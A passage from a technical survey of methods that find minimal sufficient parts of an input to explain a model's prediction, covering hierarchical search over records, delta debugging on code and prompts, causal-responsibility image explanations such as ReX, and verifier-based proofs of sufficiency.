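One of their examples is a network-scan record that a classifier should label as an audio device. The record has a MAC address, an IP address, a list of services and a "upnp" branch with two entries about a Sonos loudspeaker. A search could first find that the "upnp" branch is enough for this label, then that one of its two entries is, and finally that the manufacturer field in this entry, "Sonos, Inc.", is. It would not have to examine the ports and protocols under "services" one by one.

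At each level down, the search has at least one sufficient choice. Suppose it has just accepted a set of branches with all their descendants attached. Keeping every child of those branches at the next level gives exactly the same input, which is already known to be sufficient, so the search only has to look for a smaller choice. This argument doesn't require monotone sufficiency, so it also holds with masking.

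To measure how close the results come to the smallest possible explanation, Pevný and colleagues created data with known answers. They generated artificial records with statistics similar to those of real records from three domains (devices on a network, hepatitis patients, and molecules tested for causing mutations), then planted patterns that decide the label. The seven types of pattern ranged from a single field to two alternative combinations of five fields each. For every domain and type, they generated 20 datasets of 20,000 records and trained a classifier on each. An explanation had to keep at least 0.9 times the network's confidence on the full record, because lower thresholds gave noisy explanations that often missed the planted pattern.

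They counted excess leaves, which are leaves in the explanation that do not belong to the pattern. Greedy addition followed by random removal left 0.07 excess leaves on average and took 0.28 seconds when it treated all nodes of the record as one flat list. When it searched level by level, it left 0.09 and took 0.05 seconds. Using the record's structure helps most when the ranking is poor. With a random ranking and no removal step, the flat search left 22 excess leaves and the level-by-level search left about 4.

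The flat search keeps a small advantage in precision. A slower fine-tuning step, which adds a few nodes and then removes the least useful ones, brought nearly all the flat searches down to 0.04 excess leaves. The best level-by-level search stopped at 0.08, because its choices at one level restrict what it can pick at the next. This difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the planted patterns make these datasets easier than real ones. Pevný and colleagues acknowledge that real classes overlap and often allow several explanations.

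The savings are larger on real malware reports, which describe what a program did when analysts ran it in an isolated environment. Sixty randomly chosen reports averaged about 99,000 nodes. All the searches below finish with random removal, and the leaf searches choose among individual leaves from the start.

| Search | Seconds | Model queries | Leaves in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, gradient ranking | 3,913 | 19,364 | 9.49 |
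| Level by level, gradient ranking | 38 | 2,686 | 1.56 |
| Leaves, Banzhaf ranking | 2,689 | 11,554 | 5.07 |
| Level by level, Banzhaf ranking | 101 | 595 | 1.33 |
| Leaves, greedy (43 smaller reports) | 8,375 | 72,064 | 1.00 |
| Level by level, greedy | 500 | 170,459 | 1.16 |

With gradient ranking, the coarse start made the search about a hundred times faster and the explanations smaller. The explanations probably shrank because a ranking of tens of thousands of individual leaves contains many mistakes, and the removal step can repair only some of them. Only the greedy search over leaves always found a single sufficient leaf, and it took more than two hours per report. The number of queries is an imperfect measure of running time. In the table, the greedy level-by-level search made more than twice as many queries as the greedy leaf search but finished in a fraction of the time.

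Many of the explanations consisted of a single field, the date and time when the analysis started. The malware and the harmless programs came from different periods, so the network had learned to tell them apart by date. Pevný and colleagues normalised all time-related fields and retrained the network, after which the explanations made sense. This mistake would have been much harder to spot in an explanation with 70 leaves, the size that an existing method for graph networks produced on the same reports.

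### Delta debugging

Records have a natural hierarchy, but some inputs are just long lists of lines or words. Delta debugging cuts such a list into equal parts and uses these as the coarse units. Software developers first used it to find which part of a long web page made the Mozilla browser crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed its best-known algorithm, ddmin. To explain a prediction, researchers replace the test "the program still crashes" with "the network still gives the same label".

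Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *WDD*, describe ddmin as a loop that starts with n = 2:

1. Split the list into n parts and test each part alone. If one is sufficient, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
2. Otherwise, test what is left when each part is dropped. If the rest is sufficient, drop the part and continue with n − 1 parts.
3. Otherwise, double n. Stop when the parts already consist of single elements.

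Suppose a program has eight lines and the network keeps its label whenever lines 3 and 6 are both present. If ddmin stores its results so that it never repeats a test, it proceeds like this:

| Test | Lines that remain | Same label? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4, then 5–8 | no |
| 3–6 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, each pair alone | no |
| 7 | 3–8 | yes, so lines 1 and 2 go |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no |
| 9 | 3–6 | yes, so lines 7 and 8 go |
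| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6, each line alone | no |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | yes, so line 4 goes |
| 16 | 3, 6 | yes, so line 5 goes |

The search stops here because tests 10 and 13 showed that neither line is enough alone. It used 16 queries, twice as many as one pass of greedy deletion. The two lines lie in different halves, so the first six tests all fail. Halving works much better if the evidence is concentrated. If the label depends on a single line out of 1,024, each halving takes at most two tests, so ddmin finds the line within 20 queries.

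In the worst case, the number of queries ddmin makes grows with the square of the input length. This happens when only one element can be removed at a time and ddmin always tries that element last. After each removal it goes through all the remaining elements again, so it can take at least as many queries as backward selection. But ddmin guarantees a 1-minimal result even when sufficiency is not monotone, because it stops only when no remaining element can be removed on its own.

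A 1-minimal result can still be much larger than necessary. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an eight-line Python program. Line 5 sets a variable c to 3, line 7 computes c again from earlier lines, and line 8 crashes when it uses c. After 30 tests, ddmin has removed only line 5. The other seven lines depend on one another, so none can be removed on its own. Lines 5 and 8 alone would also have produced the crash.

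Zhang and colleagues trace the same program through ProbDD, a probabilistic variant of ddmin that estimates how likely each element is to be necessary and tries to remove the least likely ones together. With a lucky random choice, it finds the two-line version in eight tests. Across 76 benchmarks, it needed 52% fewer queries and 27% less time than ddmin, and the results did not differ significantly in size. Unlike ddmin, it does not guarantee a 1-minimal result. The benchmarks were ordinary programs and data files, so the savings on neural networks may differ.

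Cutting a program into equal pieces of text also tends to destroy its syntax. Misherghi and Su's hierarchical delta debugging avoids much of this by working on the syntax tree, in which a program branches into functions, functions into statements, and statements into expressions. It applies ddmin to the nodes just below the root, then to the children of the surviving nodes, and so on down. Pevný and colleagues descend through JSON records in the same way but choose the nodes at each level by ranking or greedy addition. A single descent may leave nodes that became removable during it. Tools therefore repeat the descent until no single node can be removed, a condition Zhou and colleagues call 1-tree-minimality.

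The nodes at one level can differ in size. In one compiler test, the largest part that ddmin tried to drop contained 8,752 tokens (words and symbols of code) and the smallest contained 5. A large part is more likely to contain something essential, so attempts to drop it usually fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the list of nodes into parts with roughly equal numbers of tokens. On 62 benchmarks, this reduced the running time of hierarchical delta debugging by 51% on average and made the results 9% smaller. Sentences and record branches also vary in length, so explanation searches could probably benefit from this too.

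### What networks for code turned out to need

The first studies to apply ddmin to neural networks examined models that process program code. In 2021, Rabin and colleagues tested their tool, SIVAND, on four such networks. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, detect where a Python function uses the wrong variable.

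On examples the models labelled correctly, SIVAND removed an average of 62% of the tokens for Code2Vec and 61% for Code2Seq. For the variable task, it removed 94% with the recurrent network and 89% with the transformer. These last two figures count only removable tokens, because the search had to keep every occurrence of a variable. Even so, both networks evidently needed very little apart from the variable names. Across the models, SIVAND shrank correctly labelled inputs by 62.9% and wrongly labelled ones by 64.8%, so a short explanation doesn't indicate that the prediction is right.

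In one example, Code2Vec correctly names an Android method "onCreate". A programmer might infer the name from several clues, such as the use of Android functions or the call to the parent class's method of the same name. SIVAND removed almost all of these clues, leaving a nearly unreadable line that still contained a call to "onCreate". The network presumably copied the name from that call.

Removing code from the method sometimes raised the network's score for the name. The score started at 1.0, dropped to 0.46 at one intermediate version, and rose to 0.86 at a shorter one.

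The size of the smallest removable piece also affects the explanation. For a method that Code2Vec correctly names "main", a search over nodes of the syntax tree leaves an empty method with the parameter "String args", which suggests that the network recognises the signature. A search over single characters keeps a call to something named "Main" in the method's body. Either remainder is enough for the network to make the same prediction. Rabin and colleagues regard the two as complementary, and neither should be read as the only reason for the prediction.

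In the naming task, where methods had 76 tokens on average, SIVAND tried about 350 candidates per method. Only about 37 were valid Java that the networks could process, so a search that ignores the syntax tree can waste most of its attempts. The average reduction took 106 seconds for Code2Vec and 59 for Code2Seq. In the variable task, where the networks accept any sequence of tokens, the average was below four seconds.

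In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used the same algorithm to check whether networks that detect security flaws rely on the flaws themselves. They shrank each program that a network had correctly labelled "vulnerable" and then tested whether the remaining snippet still contained the original flaw. They allowed only snippets that compiled and had no new flaws, to avoid running the network on random fragments.

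Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a network detects. The new measure, signal-aware recall, counts a detection only if the flaw is still present in the minimised snippet. On a set of simple artificial programs, a graph-based network had a recall of 99.7% but a signal-aware recall of 62.7%. The figures were 99.9% and 76.8% on a more varied artificial set, and 69.8% and 60.8% on real code from GitHub. One vulnerable program copied eleven characters into a space for ten. The search removed the copying statement, and the network still labelled the rest "vulnerable".

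If the snippet lacks the flaw, the network does not need the flaw to make its prediction. The network may not need it even when the snippet still contains it, because the result is only 1-minimal and a smaller sufficient snippet without the flaw might exist. Suneja and colleagues count such cases in the network's favor and therefore treat signal-aware recall as an upper bound. The searches removed between 39% and 46% of the code on average, much less than SIVAND did in the variable task. One reason is that snippets had to compile, which also explains most of the cases in which the search could not shrink a program at all. For the GitHub programs, a search took two minutes on average and almost 15 minutes at most.

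A year later, members of the same group tried to correct the problem in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021). They used delta debugging to simplify the training programs, labeled each simplified version by whether it still contained the flaw, and added these versions to the training data. This raised signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. The networks in all three studies were small and each had a single task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models.

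### From labels to language models

A language model produces text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so a search needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. The model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) deals with both problems. It applies ddmin to a 1,749-character prompt that contains a worked example of how to translate programming requests into logical formulas.

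After each reduction, the model translates two further pairs of requests. The reduction counts as successful only if the formulas match those the model produced with the full prompt, both in the first test and when the researchers repeat it. If the model fails to produce usable formulas in the first test, the behaviour counts as lost. If the formulas differ from the original ones or change between runs, the result counts as unresolved. The search undoes the reduction in either case.

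The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024, at two levels of randomness. On average the search removed 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. It removed the labels for the example requests and their conditions less often than explanations of how the requests relate to one another, so the models apparently relied more on the pattern of the example than on the prose around it.

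Larger models generally needed less of the prompt, with the share needed falling by about 4.3 percentage points for every additional 10 billion parameters. But there were large exceptions. On average, 68% of the prompt was unnecessary for Gemma-2-9b, compared with only 44% for the larger Mistral-Small-24B. The trend is at most suggestive because it comes from twelve runs on a single prompt.

Passing the test twice also didn't reliably show that a prompt was sufficient. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each model ten more times on its own shortened prompt, four of the six models reproduced the original result every time at the lower level of randomness, and only three did at the higher level. When a model's answers vary, it would be more accurate to say that a prompt is sufficient with a certain probability, and estimating that probability takes more than two runs.

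The shortened prompts did not always work for other models either. Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens, but the other models averaged just 49% accuracy with them at the lower level of randomness. At the same level, no other model could use the prompt the search produced for Qwen-2.5-32b. The longer prompts from Gemma-2-9b and Mistral-Small-24B worked for every model. A minimal prompt therefore contains what one particular model needs, and the search removed some text that was essential for others.

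Two other projects from 2026 also return sufficient subsets. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) covers language models that fix bugs in large codebases. A selection of the code is sufficient if the model can use it to write a patch that passes the project's tests. The search looks for a 1-minimal selection, and the results are then used to train a separate model to shorten code directly. This model can be much faster than a search, but its selections are predictions and must be tested to confirm that they are sufficient.

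*SkillReducer* (2026) applies ddmin to the descriptions a language-model agent uses to choose among its stored instructions. The features are clauses of the description, and a subset is sufficient if the agent still picks the right instructions. The method assumes monotone sufficiency, which is not guaranteed for an agent's choices, so the result may contain a smaller sufficient set of clauses.

Some methods save queries by considering only continuous stretches of text. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest stretch immediately before a word that still lets a language model predict that word correctly, with a clear lead over the second most likely word. A text of n tokens has only n such stretches, so the search is much easier than one over all subsets. The result is sufficient but not necessarily minimal, because the search never removes words from the middle.

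*Knowing When to Stop* (2025) works from the beginning of a text instead. It feeds the text to a language model in chunks, such as sentences, and stops when a small classifier predicts from the model's internal signals that the chunks read so far are enough to answer a question. This saves computation, but the method doesn't check whether those chunks give the same answer as the full text. It also needs access to the model's internals, and if the crucial sentence comes last, it keeps the entire text.

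A language-model system can also use delta debugging without explaining the model's behavior. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) shorten the test inputs that make a faulty program fail before they ask a language model to repair it. A reduced input must still make the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs. The language model writes the script that shortens the inputs but takes no part in these tests, so the reduced input explains why the program fails but not why the model proposes a particular repair.

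*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) presents the method that most literally moves from sentences to words. The method first scores each sentence of the input by its estimated influence on the generated text, then divides the text further into phrases and words. It computes the scores with variants of LIME and SHAP. In a user study, 56.2% of participants preferred explanations with several levels and 43.8% preferred sentences only, but the difference was not statistically significant.

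A high score shows that a phrase influences the output, but the highest-scoring phrases together may not be enough to preserve it. To find a sufficient subset, a search could add phrases from the highest score down until the output counts as the same under the chosen rule, then try removing each one. This takes additional queries, and for generated text each query may need several runs.

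## Splitting the image regions with the most causal responsibility

A photograph has no sentences or branches to serve as ready-made coarse units, and the part that matters can be anywhere in it. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) splits the image into four rectangles at random positions, scores each rectangle by its causal responsibility for the label, and splits the high-scoring ones again. Like the searches on text and records, this method needs only masking and model queries, but its score comes from a formal theory of causation.

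The reason for using such a theory is that existing tools define an explanation in different ways. LIME shows the weights of a simpler model fitted around the input, while RISE masks random parts of the image many times and averages the network's confidence when a given pixel is visible. Both produce a heat map, but the maps measure different things. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore want to define an explanation first, then use the search to approximate one.

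### When a region counts as a cause

The simplest test for a cause is to remove something and see whether the effect disappears. This test fails when something else can produce the same effect. Suppose a network labels a photograph "bus" and either wheel alone is enough for that label. Masking only one wheel doesn't change the label, because the other is still visible, so neither wheel counts as a cause under this test. Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality (2005) fixes this by allowing other changes first. The front wheel is a cause because the label depends on it once the rear wheel is masked.

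For images, the definition is as follows. A region is a cause of the label if there is a set W of other regions such that masking W, or any part of W, leaves the label as it was, but masking W together with the region changes it. If k is the number of regions in the smallest such W, the region's responsibility is

r = 1/(k + 1)

and it is 0 if no such W exists.

An image might be split into four regions, with the front wheel in the lower left and the rear wheel in the lower right. If the network relies on the front wheel alone, masking the lower left region changes the label. No other region has to be masked first, so k = 0 and the region's responsibility is 1. The other three regions have a responsibility of 0, because the label stays the same as long as the front wheel is visible. If either wheel is enough for the label, masking one lower region changes the label only after the other has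 been masked. Then k = 1 for both lower regions, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

The 2026 paper changes the definition. What it calls sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the region. This reverses two of the scores:

| What the network needs | 2021 formula | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The front wheel | 1 | 1 |
| Either wheel | 1/2 each | 1 each |
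| Both wheels | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The newer version fits the purpose better because it favours regions that belong to small explanations. But the paper applies it inconsistently, since its pseudocode still computes 1/(k + 1), while its worked example gives two jointly needed regions 1/2 each. Other work still uses the older formula, for example *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026).

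Both versions assume that pixels are causally independent, meaning that masking one does not alter another. Chockler and colleagues argue that this holds even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, because an object placed in front of a bus hides some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. They concede that the assumption may fail for networks claimed to learn causes and not just correlations. It also looks doubtful for records in which one field determines another, such as date of birth and age.

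When pixels are independent, most of the causal theory is unnecessary. The definition of an explanation reduces to a minimal explanation under masking, which other searches use without any theory of causation. In practice, the theory contributes the score that guides the search.

### From four rectangles to a ranking of pixels

The search has seven steps:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random positions.
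2. Run the network on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible, and the result for the full image is already known, so this takes 14 queries.
3. Compute the responsibility of each rectangle from the results.
4. Cut the rectangles with high responsibility into four again and return to step 2. Stop when the rectangles are tiny or all four have the same responsibility.
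5. Start again from another random partition of the whole image.
6. Divide the score of each final rectangle evenly among its pixels, add up the scores from all partitions, and rank the pixels.
7. Mask the whole image and restore pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

Dividing the score in step 6 gives more weight to smaller, more precise rectangles. A final rectangle of 100 pixels with a responsibility of 1 adds 0.01 to each of its pixels, while one of 10,000 pixels with the same responsibility adds 0.0001.

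Step 3 must check that masking the rectangle changes the label. Both papers state this condition in the text but leave it out of the pseudocode. Without it, the unmasked image would count as a case with k = 0 for every rectangle, and all four would always score 1.

Step 4 is harder when the label requires two rectangles together, because masking one while splitting the other would immediately change the label. ReX, the tool that implements the 2026 version, keeps one rectangle intact while it refines the other, then swaps them. The intact rectangle gains no additional responsibility while the other is being refined.

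The number of queries is at most proportional to 2ˢnN, where s is the number of rectangles per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of initial partitions. In practice it can be far lower. If every cut of a 224 by 224 image leaves a quarter of the area to examine, about 12 pixels remain after six cuts. Seven rounds of 14 queries are then enough for one partition, and 20 partitions take just under 2,000 queries. If the explanation covers 3% of the image, restoring it pixel by pixel takes another 1,500, for a total of about 3,500 queries, compared with over a billion for backward selection.

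Each region is cut into only four rectangles to limit the factor 2ˢ, the number of combinations of s rectangles. Eight rectangles would have 256 combinations, and Chockler and colleagues see no gain in expressiveness from them, because repeated cuts produce the finer pieces anyway.

### Why one partition is not enough

Chockler and colleagues describe a difficult case for their method. If the object is exactly in the middle of the image and the cuts produce four equal quadrants, each quadrant holds a quarter of the object. All four are equally important, so the scores don't show where to look, and the search has to start again from a different partition.

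Random cuts rarely split an object across all four rectangles. Suppose the object fills the middle fifth of the image in each direction, and one vertical and one horizontal cut fall at random. Both cuts go through the object in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), neither does, so a single rectangle contains the whole object.

The same problem returns at later levels, though. As the rectangle shrinks around the object, the next cut is more likely to go through the object, so a single partition often ends with a rectangle that is somewhat too large. The extra margin varies between partitions, but the object tends to stay inside the rectangle, so adding up many maps gives the object higher values than its surroundings. On a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the map from a single partition was crude. With more partitions, two peaks appeared on either side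 of the person, and after 100 partitions the highest peak was clearly around the rear tyre.

The method assumes that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the regions with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues call this an observation and offer no proof. The assumption can fail when an important pixel is surrounded by unimportant ones, and using more partitions doesn't help if the search discards the right region every time. They say the assumption did not fail in their experiments, and in 2026 they add that it is most likely to fail on adversarial images.

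### What the approximation gives up

Exact responsibility is intractable to compute for whole images. Under the 2021 definition, deciding whether a single pixel is a cause is NP-complete. Under the 2026 definition, checking whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is coNP-complete, even if running the network counts as one step. One run shows whether the set is sufficient, but ruling out every smaller subset is hard because unmasking more pixels can make a sufficient set insufficient.

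Computing the responsibility is complete for FP^NP[log n], the class of quantities that a fast algorithm could find if it were given the answers to a number of NP questions that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Here the algorithm would find the size of the smallest explanation by binary search, which takes about 16 questions for 50,176 pixels. Nobody knows how to answer such questions quickly in every case.

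ReX computes responsibility for only four rectangles at a time and estimates the rest by averaging. The final set of pixels is still sufficient under masking, because the last query confirms it, but it may not be minimal. The 2021 paper states that no pixel can be removed from its explanations without changing the label, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this, because it only ever adds pixels. If the ranking is a, b, c and the network needs only b and c, the search restores all three and never checks whether a can be removed. SIS avoids this by comparing removals. The 2026 paper claims only that its explanations are sufficient and approximately minimal. A final pass of greedy deletion could remove some of the excess, using one query per restored pixel.

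There is little direct evidence on how much excess remains. Chockler and colleagues could compute exact explanations for images of 4 by 4 pixels, which have only 65,536 subsets of pixels, and their method's explanations were optimal in more than 96% of cases. An image of ordinary size offers many more opportunities for error, and no exact explanation is available for comparison.

### The 2021 experiments

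The first experiments focused on partly hidden objects, where the evidence is often in several separate places. The method ran inside the existing tool DeepCover, with 50 partitions per image. It stopped splitting a rectangle once its width or height was less than a tenth of the image's, which is a fairly coarse limit. The experiments compared it with methods including RISE, Extremal (which optimises a mask of a given area) and DeepCover's older ranking, which uses statistics from methods for locating software bugs.

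One test used MS-COCO photographs of partly hidden objects and a network designed for such images. The explanations covered less than 13% of the pixels on average, compared with 37.8% for DeepCover's older ranking. These photographs have no known correct explanation, so the researchers also added obstructions to ImageNet photographs and called the result "Photo Bombing". An obstruction should contribute nothing to the label, so a good explanation should avoid it. More than 60% of the explanations did not overlap with the obstruction, about 20% better than RISE, the next best tool.

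The advantage disappeared when nothing hid the object. An earlier version of the paper, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reports results for photographs with a red panda pasted into them. A tool succeeded if the overlap between its explanation and the panda was more than half the total area they covered together. DeepCover's older ranking succeeded in 76.7% of cases, the responsibility method in 72.3%, Extremal in 70.7% and RISE in 55.8%. Neither version reports measured running times.

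### ReX on three networks

The larger study circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026. It covers three widely used image classifiers: ResNet50 (introduced in 2015), a vision transformer (ViT, 2020) and ConvNeXt (2022). The images came from ImageNet, two collections in which people had outlined the objects (VOC2012 and ECSSD), and a new "Photobombing" set with black obstructions.

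ReX used 20 partitions and stopped at rectangles of fewer than 10 pixels. To save time, at each step it followed only the smallest combination that kept the label, so the tested version explored much less than the full algorithm would.

Most of the competing tools only rank pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied the last step of their own method to every ranking, restoring pixels from the highest-ranked down until the network gave the original label again. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet image that had to be restored. Grad-CAM computes importance from a late layer of the network, and integrated gradients and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients. KernelSHAP needs only model queries.

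| Ranking | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels with all three networks, and also on the other image collections. The comparison probably favours ReX somewhat, because it builds its ranking by testing whether a partly masked image keeps its label, and the last step uses the same test.

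The average explanation size given in the paper's introduction, 3% to 5% of the image, is right for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but the averages for the vision transformer ranged from 14% to 22% across the four collections. The other tools also needed more pixels for this network than for ConvNeXt, so the difference seems to come more from the network than from the search. Chockler and colleagues note the difference but don't explain it.

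Results on the remaining measures are more mixed. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the planted obstructions, the best result of any tool. But KernelSHAP reached 92% with explanations that covered two thirds of the picture, so most pixels evidently lie outside the obstruction, which makes the 97% less impressive than it sounds. On VOC2012, 64% of the ReX explanation was inside the outlined object, about twice the share of any other tool. On ECSSD it was 62%, slightly behind LIME (65%) and Grad-CAM (67%).

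ReX also did worse than the gradient methods on the deletion curve, a common measure that masks pixels from the top of the ranking down and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. Chockler and colleagues reject this measure because an image may contain several sufficient sets, and confidence then stays high until all of them are gone, even if the ranking is good. ReX found four such sets in one photograph of a starfish. The objection is fair, but it leaves explanation size as the main evidence, and ReX is designed to minimise size.

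A ReX explanation took about six seconds on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, four for the ranking and two for restoring pixels. LIME's ranking also took about four seconds, and RISE's about ten. Grad-CAM's ranking was almost instant, but its explanations took about four seconds in total because its less precise maps made restoring pixels slower.

### Brain scans and spectra

Extensions of ReX to other kinds of data have had to change the cuts and the stand-in values. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains a network that detects strokes in three-dimensional brain scans. The scans measure 96 by 96 by 96, or about 885,000 features. Cutting along all three axes would produce eight blocks and up to 256 combinations, so the method picks two axes at random for each cut, which keeps the number of blocks at four.

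The network was a ResNet18 trained on scans from stroke patients and healthy people, 1,236 in total, and it classified 97% of the test scans correctly. The explanations depended heavily on what replaced the masked blocks. They were on or near the visible stroke damage when the blocks were filled with zeros, but in a different part of the brain when the blocks were filled with patches from a healthy person's scan. The search found nothing interpretable when the blocks were filled with the average brightness of the patients' scans.

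The brain scans suggest that a region's responsibility depends on both the network and what replaces the masked pixels. This is still tentative, because Navaratnarajah and colleagues present individual examples and have not yet done a large numerical evaluation. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues tried a range of masking shades from black to white and found that the average overlap with the planted obstructions changed by less than 4%. But they used only flat colours on everyday photographs, and a similar average overlap doesn't prove that the individual explanations were the same.

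*SpecReX* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) masks parts of a Raman spectrum with values chosen to suit the instrument. A Raman spectrum is a curve that shows how a sample scatters laser light, and its peaks indicate which molecules are present. Setting part of the curve to zero would make it look as if the detector had saturated, so SpecReX draws a straight line between the two ends of the masked stretch and adds a little noise. This makes the stretch look like a part of the spectrum without peaks.

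They trained networks on artificial spectra in which only certain peaks determined the class, so that the right answer was known, and then counted the peaks in each tool's map. A map with fewer peaks is better because a chemist has to examine each one.

| Artificial spectra | Peaks that matter | SpecReX (class 0 / class 1) | Three SHAP variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive peak and a decoy | 1 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 276–285 |
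| Two peaks needed together, and a decoy | 2 | 22.6 / 5.5 | 279–283 |
| One decisive peak among 18 | 1 | 1.1 / 10.7 | 582–601 |

SpecReX was much more selective than SHAP throughout, but it had trouble when the network needed two distant peaks together, even though the network for these spectra was the only one with 100% accuracy. One likely reason is that SpecReX keeps a single continuous stretch of the curve in each test, so a stretch that contains both peaks also contains everything between them. The count also doesn't measure whether the peaks are the right ones. For that, Blake and colleagues rely on selected examples, in which the maps did highlight the decisive peaks.

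All these versions share the weakness of testing inputs unlike anything in the network's training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) acknowledges that this is true of virtually every masked image ReX tests.

The method is also less useful when a label means that something is absent. Masking can show which part of a scan led a network to output "tumour", but no particular part is responsible for the output "no tumour". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, therefore ask what would have to change in the scan for the network to label it "tumour". They find the most similar scan that already has that label from the network and take the pixel values from its ReX explanation. Then they shift a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan towards these values, step by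 step, until the label changes. If it never does, they try a larger rectangle.

They applied this to 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that networks had labelled as healthy or benign, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from image-generating models. The altered images show what would change this particular network's label, and that need not look like a real tumour. For the source scans, they use both ordinary ReX explanations and a stricter kind they call complete. A complete explanation must be sufficient, and masking it must also change the label. This second condition usually makes the explanation larger.

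## Proving removals for groups of features at once

Masking a feature tests only one replacement value, and a different value might change the label. Suppose a search has dropped ten pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the label changes only when five particular pixels are above 0.9 and the other five are below 0.1. Filling all ten with black, grey or white doesn't change the label, and random values would change it only once in ten billion attempts on average. A verifier covers every combination, so if it finishes, it has either found one that changes the label or proved that none exists.

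Each proof usually takes much longer than running the network, so deciding whether to remove many features with a single test matters even more in verified searches.

### Turning sufficiency into a query

A verification query consists of a network, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The verifier looks for an input that meets P and leads to an output that meets Q. To test whether a subset S is sufficient, Bassan and Katz choose these conditions:

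P: zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S

Q: c(z) ≠ c(x)

Such an input is a counterexample, and S is sufficient if the verifier proves that none exists. When dropped features can change by at most ε, P also restricts them to that range.

With ten possible labels, Q amounts to nine questions, one for each label that might overtake the predicted one. A "yes" to any of them is enough to reject S. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore start with the label the network scored second highest, because it is the most likely to overtake. On one traffic-sign network, this change alone shortened the average search from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

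The verifier may also run out of time. The search then has to keep the feature, because removing it has not been proved safe. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a longer run would have removed.

Greedy deletion makes one query per pixel, so a 28 by 28 image takes 784 queries. A one-hour limit leaves an average of 4.6 seconds for each. Bassan and Katz set this limit for every search on a network with only 40 ReLU nodes. Only 16% of their searches on handwritten digits finished, even with the shortcuts they had added.

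### Bounding the minimum from both sides

Bassan and Katz's method (preprint 2022, published 2023) runs two threads in parallel. One thread greedily deletes features, so the size of its current subset is an upper bound on the size of the minimum explanation. The other looks for small sets of features that can change the label when they are free to vary, and uses them to derive a lower bound on that size.

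The second thread begins by freeing one feature at a time while all the others keep their actual values, then frees pairs of the remaining features. Every explanation contains all the single features it finds and at least one member of each pair, which gives the lower bound

LB = (number of single features found) + (fewest features that include a member of every pair found)

Suppose the thread has found two such single features and the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}. Features a and d cover all three pairs, and no single feature does, so the lower bound is 2 + 2 = 4.

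Covering the pairs with as few features as possible is the vertex cover problem again, but a lower bound doesn't require an exact solution. If no two pairs share a feature, the cover needs a different feature for each pair, so the number of such pairs can serve as a weaker bound. Finding the pairs takes longer than testing single features, because an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. In the experiments, the lower bound rose steeply while the thread tested single pixels, then much more slowly.

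The lower bound also saves queries in the deletion thread. That thread never tries to drop a feature that can change the label on its own, and once it has dropped one member of a pair, it keeps the other without testing it.

Another shortcut is to reuse counterexamples. When the verifier finds a picture with a different label, the search sets the already dropped pixels to their values in that picture and frees one more pixel. If the label can now change, that pixel has to stay. This query is quick because only one pixel varies. If the label can't change, the search still has to run the full query, because the label might change with other values of the dropped pixels.

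Bassan and Katz tested the method on 100 images of digits and 100 of clothing, choosing those on which their networks were least certain. They compared it with their own version of Ignatiev and colleagues' one-by-one search. For the digits, their method had settled 40.4% more pixels after an hour, and its subsets were 9.7% smaller. The average subset was at most 1.61 times the minimum size. Most of these searches had not finished, so many of the subsets were probably not yet minimal, but the ratio is still valid because both bounds hold throughout the search.

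### Bundles

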